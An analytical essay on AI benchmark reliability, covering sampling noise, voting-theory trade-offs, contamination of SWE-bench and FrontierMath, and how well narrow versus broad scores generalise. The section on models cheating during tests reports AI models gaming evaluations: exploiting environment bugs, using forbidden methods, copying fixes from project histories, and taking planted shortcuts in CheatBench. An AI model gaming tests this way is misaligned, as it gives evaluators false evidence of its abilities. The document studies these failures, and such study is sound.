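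Pooling does not always work so well. In a similar analysis of five models run on four safety benchmarks through four harnesses, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates the reliability at 0.25. The interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the combined ranking could be useless or very good. Most of the variance arose because different benchmarks favoured different models. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses, the projected reliability is only 0.51.

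Other sources of noise have little to do with breadth and affect narrow benchmarks as well as broad ones. Many benchmarks use an AI model to grade answers, and this judge may favour one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges reduces this problem, and that adding questions does not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that noise from questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs averages out within one evaluation, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the test.

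### Tasks as voters

The calculations above treat disagreement between tasks as noise that averages out. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat it as a voting problem, in which tasks are voters, models are candidates, and the benchmark needs a rule for combining the votes. A cardinal benchmark, in their terms, averages each model's scores across tasks. An ordinal benchmark uses only each task's ranking of the models, and usually orders them by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

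Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate them for ordinal benchmarks:

- No single task decides the overall ranking by itself.
- If every task puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on which other models are present.
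- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

Win rates fail the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, then add a fourth model, D.

| Tasks | Ranking without D | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, models A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each over their rivals, and C has 7. With D, B has 19 wins, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. (The paper prints 17 for A, an error that doesn't affect the order.) B now leads A, although A, B and C rank in the same order as before on every task. B gained more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on six.

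Arrow's theorem doesn't say how large such effects are, and it doesn't cover averages of scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two quantities that they could measure. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the ranking of models. For n tasks and m models it is

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where Σ is found by adding up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. W is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

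Sensitivity is the most that an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking. For cardinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change is replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. If half the answers become random, every gap halves, and so does the task's influence on the average. The researchers searched for the mixture of noise levels that would change the ranking most, usually keeping at least 1% of each task intact. For ordinal benchmarks, they ranked the top 20% of models, then searched the other 80% for the models whose addition would most change that ranking.

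They measured the disturbance in two ways. The first, τ, is the share of model pairs that swap order in the ranking. The second is the largest change in any model's rank, as a fraction of the largest possible change.

The seven cardinal benchmarks were GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard, MTEB, OpenLLM, MMLU and VTAB. For comparison, Zhang and Hardt built a "constant" benchmark, which repeats one task 100 times, and a "random" one, in which all scores are arbitrary. Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 using τ and 0.77 using the largest move. No real benchmark did clearly better than a straight line between the constant and random benchmarks.

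| Benchmark | Tasks | Diversity | Pairs that swap (τ) | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 9 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

OpenLLM has the fewest tasks of the three but by far the greatest diversity, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to breadth in this sense. Its tasks range from common sense to mathematics, while those in GLUE are mostly kinds of text classification. The researchers also split ImageNet's photographs into 20 artificial tasks, but the ranking barely changed because these were really all one task.

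The eleven ordinal benchmarks were BigCode, three versions of HELM and seven versions of HEIM, which tests image generators. The correlations were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because the researchers had to fill in missing scores. On more than half of these benchmarks, adding carefully chosen weak models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the ranking.

### How much the trade-off proves

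Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. No reweighting can change the result if all tasks rank the models identically, but some reweighting probably can if the tasks disagree. The experiments show how large the effect is and that it occurred in every existing benchmark.

Sensitivity also measures the worst case, while sampling error describes what typically happens. A large benchmark can have small sampling error and high sensitivity at once. An adversary could swap more than half of the pairs in the OpenLLM ranking, but someone who chose slightly different weights in good faith would swap far fewer. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half of each task's answers to stay intact, τ for OpenLLM fell from 0.54 to 0.13.

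Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, object to the use of Arrow's theorem because it covers rules that must work for every conceivable combination of rankings, and real benchmarks don't produce every combination. Preferences are single-peaked if the models can be lined up, for example from smallest to largest, so that each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it. When preferences are single-peaked, a majority vote between each pair of models produces a consistent ranking, and adding another model cannot reverse the order of two that were already there.

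They checked this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer as the voters. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the preferences were single-peaked on every subject, so the impossibility can be avoided in some cases, and evaluators can test for them. But majority votes could form a cycle on 51 of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Since the voters were measures rather than tasks, the result does not show that the impossibility can be avoided as often when the voters are the tasks in a broad benchmark.

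Developers often compare two sets of training data on small models and assume that the better set will also be better for a large one. Heineman and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which that assumption holds. They defined signal as the spread of scores between models, and noise as how much one model's score varies over the last steps of its training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.7 percentage points. The ratio of signal to noise predicted which benchmarks gave small-model results that held for large models, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

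Larger collections were not always better. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57 together, and using only those 16 raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 percentage points. The gain comes from choosing good subjects rather than from using fewer of them, since a random 16 would not have the same advantage.

The average over all 30 of their benchmarks ranked pairs of large models correctly 69% of the time, worse than 17 of the 20 individual benchmarks for which the paper's main results give figures. But when the researchers used small models to predict a larger model's score, the error for the average was about 1%, better than for 15 of the 20. An average can be smooth and predictable and still hide the differences between two similar models.

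The scoring rule sometimes made more difference than breadth. Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct text instead of by the number of correct answers. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct decisions from 51%, barely better than chance, to 90%, with the same problems and models. The models were small by current standards, and the gain was largest on tasks they could hardly do, so it may be smaller for frontier systems.

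### The sense in which the premise is true

The premise that narrow measures are more reliable holds if "reliable" means how closely a score from a given number of questions matches performance across the measure's own domain. Tasks in a narrow domain usually resemble each other, so it matters less which ones are chosen, and fewer questions are needed. The premise also holds in Zhang and Hardt's worst case, but partly for the trivial reason that a benchmark with one task has no weights to change.

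Among the benchmarks people actually use, broader ones do not always give less stable scores. In Hardy and colleagues' study of nine agent benchmarks, only two could have exceeded a reliability of 0.75 for ranking models within their own domain, even with unlimited tasks. All nine together reached 0.75 for ranking models on agent tasks in general, which is a much wider claim. The comparison is rough, since the full collection has 13 harnesses and each benchmark alone has only two or three. But a narrow test with one harness and one scoring method can easily be less stable than a broad one that varies them, and an assessor can tell which is more stable only by measuring both.

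## What training for the test does to narrow and broad scores

When developers train a model to raise a score, the score can stop measuring what it used to measure, even if it stays the same from run to run. This is the strongest objection to Vaintrob's first premise, because a narrow test is easier to train for than a broad one. A developer who wants a better result on a set of Python problems can collect more Python problems to train on. Raising an average over 30 unrelated tests takes 30 such efforts, unless something improves all the scores at once.

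Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks the problem is worst for regulators, since developers will optimise against whatever threshold a rule contains.

Training for the test does little harm when the only way to raise the score is to get better at the activity. Someone who wants to win more chess games against many different opponents has to play better chess. But the adversary that beat KataGo trained against only that one opponent, so it could win without playing good Go.

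A score can rise in four main ways without a matching rise in ability. The model may have seen the answers in training, it may have practised on very similar tasks, the scoring may reward the wrong thing, or the model may cheat during the test.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, is especially vulnerable because it uses resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the programmers' own fixes and the tests that check them. A model is given the report and the old code but not the tests, and its fix must pass all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

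The projects in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, and many developers train on such code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so when given only a problem's ID.

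This kind of memory can change results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added overall, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it without that memory.

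Developers can search their training data for test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several kinds of contamination that this search can miss. The data may include paraphrased questions, which don't match the original text, or other datasets derived from the benchmark. Even when the questions are hidden, information about them gets into the model if a developer keeps testing on them and adjusting the model to the results.

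A broad score gives some protection against a developer deliberately training on one test, because the other tests are unaffected. It gives much less protection against accidental contamination, because training data drawn from much of the public web probably includes many public benchmarks. A narrow test made of unpublished questions is therefore safer from contamination than a broad collection of well-known benchmarks.

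### Training on similar tasks

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A check like this can rule out copied questions, but the training may still prepare a model for a particular test by giving it a lot of practice at the same kind of task.

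A model that has practised fixing bugs may really be better at fixing bugs, but comparing it with a model that has not practised is unfair. One remedy, called train-before-test, gives every model the same practice first. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that this makes comparisons more consistent, but that on reasoning tasks the results depend heavily on the practice material. The paper proposes a version that needs no separate training set.

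Practice also distorts a score if the test covers only part of the domain it is meant to measure. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check, and that these are often a narrow slice of the ability in the benchmark's name. shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do.

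Clear, automatic scoring is one reason to trust narrow metrics, but it also makes them easy to train for. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, included tasks requiring more judgement, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing evaluations may be harder than the coding tasks, so the result doesn't prove that training caused the difference. It is still a reason not to assume that progress on checkable tasks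 carries over to work that needs judgement.

A broad metric is harder to train for only if its parts require different practice. A model that gets better at eliminating implausible options may improve on all of 30 multiple-choice tests, even if each covers a different subject.

### Faulty scoring

OpenAI's February audit also examined the scoring of SWE-bench Verified. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

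These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the full 500. If models can't pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to show progress.

Strict tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests require, while an equally capable model that hasn't may use a different name and fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation of the benchmark.

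OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder benchmark that would resist contamination. The four models that led the older benchmark also led this one, with much lower scores, and OpenAI's own checks found fewer signs of contamination. But a day after the recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, made with help from Claude. It found that many of the tests barely checked the feature the model had to write, and that one required the model's code to give the wrong answer.

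OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict or too lenient and instructions that were incomplete or misleading.

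The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rough calculation suggests that not all of this rise came from sound work. Of the 200 tasks in the smaller count, about 30 were mainly too lenient, which leaves 170 that could fail a good solution. The other 561 of the 731 tasks should not. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 26 must be on tasks that could fail a good solution. The models passed those by guessing the missing details, remembering them or finding them somewhere.

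Such problems also affect mathematics benchmarks, even though an answer in mathematics is usually right or wrong. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. This means 42% had contained errors. Epoch AI's earlier article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had mentioned known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and treated 10% as a conservative estimate.

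Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also means that few outsiders can spot errors. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. An AI-assisted review found the errors, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May that the review had flagged about a third of the problems.

A common way to make a benchmark hard is to keep only the questions that a current model fails, but this also concentrates the benchmark's errors. Suppose there are 1,000 questions to start with, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key. If the model solves 70% of the 950 sound questions, 285 of them remain. All 50 faulty questions probably remain too, so their share rises from 5% to 15%. shash42 points out that the filter also discards some questions the model got right by luck and keeps some it got wrong by bad luck, so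 the next model's score will rise even if it is no more capable.

Errors do less harm to rankings than to scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post and so a weak source, reports that correcting FrontierMath raised all scores but left the ranking mostly unchanged. Koyejo describes a stronger example from 2019, when Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while the order of the models hardly changed. But Koyejo warns that this stability doesn't hold when some developers have trained for the test more than others.

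The coding and mathematics benchmarks are both fairly narrow, yet both had faults. Averaging many tests reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but it doesn't remove the effect of a fault that shifts most of the scores in the same direction, such as rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form.

### Models that cheat during the test

A model can also get a high score by cheating, even if its developer never trained it on the test. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks than from any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids.

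METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. It also calculated the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, under two other rules.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

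More test runs would not settle which rule is right. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, so the result may be too low. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have honestly solved every task it cheated on. Leaving out the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

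For a risk assessor, the difference between 11 and 270 hours could decide whether a model needs extra precautions. METR looked beyond its own suite to benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from these concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. This broader evidence was useful because the single metric had failed, although METR did not say that the other scores were free of cheating.

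Models cheat much more often in some activities than in others. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives models a chance to take a shortcut in each of ten task categories. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5% of cases on some game tasks, but in 100% on knowledge work such as writing reports. Overall rates ran from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers planted the shortcuts, so these rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tests, but an evaluator who looks for cheating only in games could badly underestimate it elsewhere.

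### How far an index dilutes the damage

Defenders of broad metrics can reply that gaming one component hardly moves an index. On an average of ten equally weighted tests, a 20-point gain on one test adds only 2 points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a developer with a limited budget. Training on each dataset uses part of that budget and can raise the score only so far, and the developer looks for a set of datasets within the budget that would put its model first. Adding datasets to the index usually makes each one less useful to that developer.

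A two-point difference can change a ranking, even though it is a small difference in ability. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure covering coding, scientific reasoning and other work. If an index has ten equally weighted components, gaining ten points on one of them is enough to close a one-point gap.

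The reply also assumes that the tests have separate faults. If one trick raises scores on six of the ten tests by 20 points each, the index rises by 12. Adding more tests with the same weakness does not reduce this distortion, which supports Vaintrob's doubt that distortions cancel out across benchmarks.

Tests in different subjects can easily share the same weakness. shash42 reports that a program can answer at least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a benchmark that combines text and images, without seeing the images. Wrong options in a multiple-choice test are often artificial, so the right one may stand out. Adding questions from more subjects would not fix this if their writers produce the options the same way.

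The components of an index can also share a weakness in the service that runs the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a science benchmark through some providers and below 40% through others. Running every component through a bad provider would lower all their scores. The steady index figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore only weak reassurance. If cheating had raised several component scores, the single index number would not have shown it.

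But an index has an advantage over a single benchmark because its makers can replace a bad component. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anyone who had relied on SWE-bench Pro alone had to start again. Replacing a component may, however, mean that old and new values of the index are no longer comparable.

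### Features that protect a score

The best protection against contamination is to use tasks that did not exist, or that nobody outside could see, when the developer finished the model. Games meet this condition because each game produces new positions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar approach for other subjects, in which organisers would keep the tasks sealed until developers had submitted their final models, test all the models with one harness, and then publish everything. Publication would let outsiders find the kind of errors that stayed hidden in FrontierMath. But the organisers would need new tasks for every round, and it would be hard to tell whether a better score meant a better model or an easier exam.

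New tasks don't stop developers from training models on similar ones, nor do they prevent scoring errors or cheating. To address these problems, evaluators need to vary the kinds of task, check that the tests accept every correct solution, and read records of what the models did. They should also publish results under more than one rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating, as METR did, because a single figure would have hidden most of the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol.

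None of these features requires a metric to be narrow. A narrow metric is easier to train for deliberately, which weakens Vaintrob's first premise whenever developers have a reason to raise the score. Auditing one benchmark of 500 problems also takes far less work than auditing the 20 benchmarks in an index, but how much this helps depends on how thorough the audit is. Three experts reviewed every problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of faulty problems still got through.

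## Generalisability: what a score on one task says about others

Even if nobody has trained for the test or cheated on it, a chess rating measures only skill at chess. Vaintrob's second premise is that narrow metrics are harder to generalise from. Psychologists have argued about the same trade-off since the 1950s, because employers who wanted to predict job performance from a test of an hour or two had to choose between measuring one thing well and measuring many things roughly.

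### The bandwidth–fidelity dilemma

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser called this problem the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, first published in 1957. They took the terms from communication engineering. In testing, bandwidth is the range of abilities a test covers, and fidelity is how accurately it measures them.

Suppose an employer has an hour to test each applicant. A one-hour arithmetic test might have a reliability of 0.95. If the employer instead tests six abilities for ten minutes each, with equally good questions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives each short test a reliability of 0.76. Cronbach and Gleser thought that less accurate tests were sometimes the better choice. Rough estimates of six abilities can be more useful than a precise estimate of one, particularly if the employer can check them before making a decision that is hard to reverse.

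The dispute returned in the 1990s over personality tests for hiring. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (1996) argued that job performance is broad, since it includes working hard, getting on with colleagues and following rules. They concluded that a broad trait such as conscientiousness should predict job performance better than a narrow one such as tidiness.

Defenders of narrow traits had evidence too. Michael Ashton (1998) reported that narrow scales for responsibility and risk-taking predicted misconduct at work better than the broad "Big Five" personality traits did. Sampo Paunonen, Mitchell Rothstein and Douglas Jackson (1999) argued that adding narrow traits together loses information. Suppose that two narrow traits correlate at 0.3, and that one correlates with job performance at 0.3 and the other at −0.1. Their sum correlates with performance at only 0.12, because the second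 trait partly cancels the first. An employer who keeps the two scores separate and gives each the best weight gets a correlation of 0.36.

However, the employer can find the best weights only by testing many workers and recording how well they do at work. Without that information, separate scores are harder to use than a single one. The dispute is also partly about what the employer wants to predict. Misconduct is a much narrower outcome than overall performance, so it isn't surprising that narrower traits predicted it well.

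### How a less reliable test can predict better

Psychometricians have a formula for how much measurement noise weakens a prediction. Let ρ be the correlation between two things when both are measured perfectly. The correlation between their actual scores is

r = ρ × √(R(test) × R(target)),

where each R is a reliability. This is the attenuation formula. To keep the example simple, assume that the target is measured perfectly, so R(target) is 1.

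- A narrow test with a reliability of 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.4 with the target predicts it at 0.4 × √0.95 = 0.39.
- A broad test with a reliability of 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.7 predicts it at 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54.

The broad test is much noisier but predicts the target better. It accounts for 29% of the variation in the target, compared with 15% for the narrow test. Making the narrow test perfectly reliable would raise its correlation with the target only from 0.39 to 0.40. The broad test's reliability would have to fall to about 0.31 before the two tests predicted equally well.

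This is a serious problem for Vaintrob's conclusion that weaker generalisability is worth accepting in return for trust. An assessor who wants to know about something outside the narrow domain may find a rough measurement of something closer to it more useful than a precise measurement from within that domain.

Her conclusion can also be defended if the narrow test's true correlation is better known than the broad test's. The calculation treats the true correlations as known. Psychologists can estimate them from large numbers of employees, but nobody has comparable data on AI models and serious harm. If the broad test's true correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, its prediction could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.70, and a cautious assessor might prefer a narrow test whose correlation is known to be 0.4. But a narrow test's correlation can also be unknown. Nobody knows, for example,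 how well a Go rating predicts the ability to attack a power grid.

### Skill at chess in people and in programs

A correlation also depends on who takes the test. François Chollet makes this point about chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing how to play, and a person has time for only a limited number of games. Someone who becomes a strong player must have learned efficiently, so their skill at chess is evidence of abilities that are useful elsewhere.

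A chess program doesn't have to learn this way. Its engineers can build in the rules and a method of searching through moves, or they can train it on far more games than a person could play. The program's skill then shows how capable the engineers are and how much computing power they had, but not whether the program could learn anything else. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises Chollet as arguing that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Chollet therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with and how much practice it had.

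"Superhuman at Go" is a good example for Vaintrob because Go programs can do nothing else, so a higher rating among them is no evidence of wider ability.

General-purpose language models are a different case, because the same model plays chess, writes code and answers questions about medicine. Developers usually don't write special chess code for it, but its training data includes chess games, and they can always add more. Chollet's argument therefore still applies to any skill they trained directly. Researchers need to compare scores across tasks to find out how well one score predicts another.

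### Game scores and other benchmarks

In *LLM Chess*, 44 language models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The 15 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average, while the other 29 won 0.7%. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so this suggests that the training carried over to chess. But the two groups differed in other ways too, and part of the gap came from how well the models followed instructions. Failure to give a valid response ended 71.9% of the other models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games.

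The benefit was also limited. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 reached a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, only slightly above the average player there. A conventional chess engine would beat it easily but could not write code, so a higher chess rating does not indicate broader abilities when comparing these two kinds of program.

Among the language models alone, chess scores correlated at 0.69 with scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The p-value was 0.089, which corresponds to a sample of about seven models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be very strong or absent.

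*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares models' scores on several video games with their scores on 20 benchmarks. Scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while scores on Ace Attorney, a text-heavy courtroom game, correlated with scores on a language test. These pairings are plausible, but they are based on only eight models. With so few models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and about one of the 20 comparisons for each game would pass that threshold by chance.

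Correlations can also differ greatly within one study. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) reports that one language game, Private/Shared, correlates at 0.98 with one test of a cognitive ability and at −0.04 with another. A reference game, in which players pick out an item from a description, correlates at −0.33 with one of the tests. These studies are too small to establish how well game scores predict other scores in general, but they suggest that it depends heavily on the game.

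### One factor behind many scores

Larger studies compare benchmarks with each other. As Spearman reported in 1904, people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Researchers measure this pattern by looking for the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible, which they call the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variation is

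(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

A high share therefore means the tests are strongly correlated on average. According to Krakauer, the share is typically 40–60% in people. It is usually higher in language models.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through a single harness. The data, from 6 July 2026, cover 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

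*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result from the same leaderboard. Krakauer used a smaller set of published scores, covering models from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1. An older study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample.

| Study | Models with full data | Tests | Variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
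| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different methods. Krakauer's figure is high partly because he used few tests. With a correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 81% for 12 tests and 83% for five.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give these two medians in the opposite order, probably by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

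These results weaken the second premise considerably. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, a model's score on one accounts for about 62% of the variation in scores on the other. If scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an assessor who predicts the average for every model will typically be wrong by 20 points. Using each model's score on the first benchmark reduces that error to about 12 points, which could still be the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one.

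Zhu also tested whether several factors, each a different weighted combination of the other scores, predict a benchmark better than a simple average. He predicted scores on each of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from the other 11. One of the four was GDPval, the sample of knowledge work that Vaintrob considers unusually thoughtful. The simple average accounted for 77% of the variation, and several factors accounted for 81%.

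The simple average's 77% compares with the 62% calculated above for a single benchmark, and averaging should produce an improvement of about this size. If all the tests correlate with each other at r, the average of k of them accounts for a share kr²/(1 + (k − 1)r) of the variation in another test. At r = 0.79, this share is 77% for 11 tests and 73% for three. This supports the premise that a broad average generalises better than one narrow score, but averaging a few narrow scores gives most of the improvement.

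Zhu's prediction task was easier than it seems because the 11 benchmarks he used to predict each economic benchmark always included the other three economic ones. He didn't try predicting all four from academic tests alone. The advantage of using several factors also disappeared when he used decision-tree methods, which fitted the economic benchmarks less well.

### How much comes from size and date

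Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this alone makes benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that includes only recent models can easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

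Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in language models is largely a stand-in for size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Human test-takers have no equivalent, so psychologists' methods don't allow for it. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers of the leading models no longer publish parameter counts, so Zhu instead used release dates, which explained about half of the variation in his general factor. When he removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share of what the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was small, and the interval for this drop includes zero.

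As a rough illustration, if release date accounts for half of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, a correlation of 0.79 between them would fall to 0.58 among models released at the same time. The table gives the share of the variation in another benchmark that one test, or the average of three or 11 tests, would then explain.

| Correlation between tests | 1 test | 3 tests | 11 tests |
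|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, models from all dates | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| 0.58, models from one date | 34% | 47% | 54% |

The choice between narrow and broad metrics matters more when models are close in age. A single benchmark is enough to show that a 2026 model is more capable than a 2023 model at most things. It is much weaker evidence about which of two new models is better at a task the benchmark doesn't cover, which is often what a buyer or regulator wants to know.

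Newer models really are more capable, so the effect of date is not pure error, and a score that shows how far a model has progressed along this trend is useful. Zhu accepts this, and says that the adjustment is meant to identify what benchmarks measure beyond the passage of time.

*AI Cartography*, a study of the Open LLM Leaderboard by Hardy and colleagues, divided performance into a general factor, a part specific to each benchmark, and noise. The general factor rose consistently with model size, but the part specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly depended on size. It depended mainly on how developers had tuned the model. The tuning that raised it most went with a lower specific score on MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, so a developer could raise one narrow score while lowering another.

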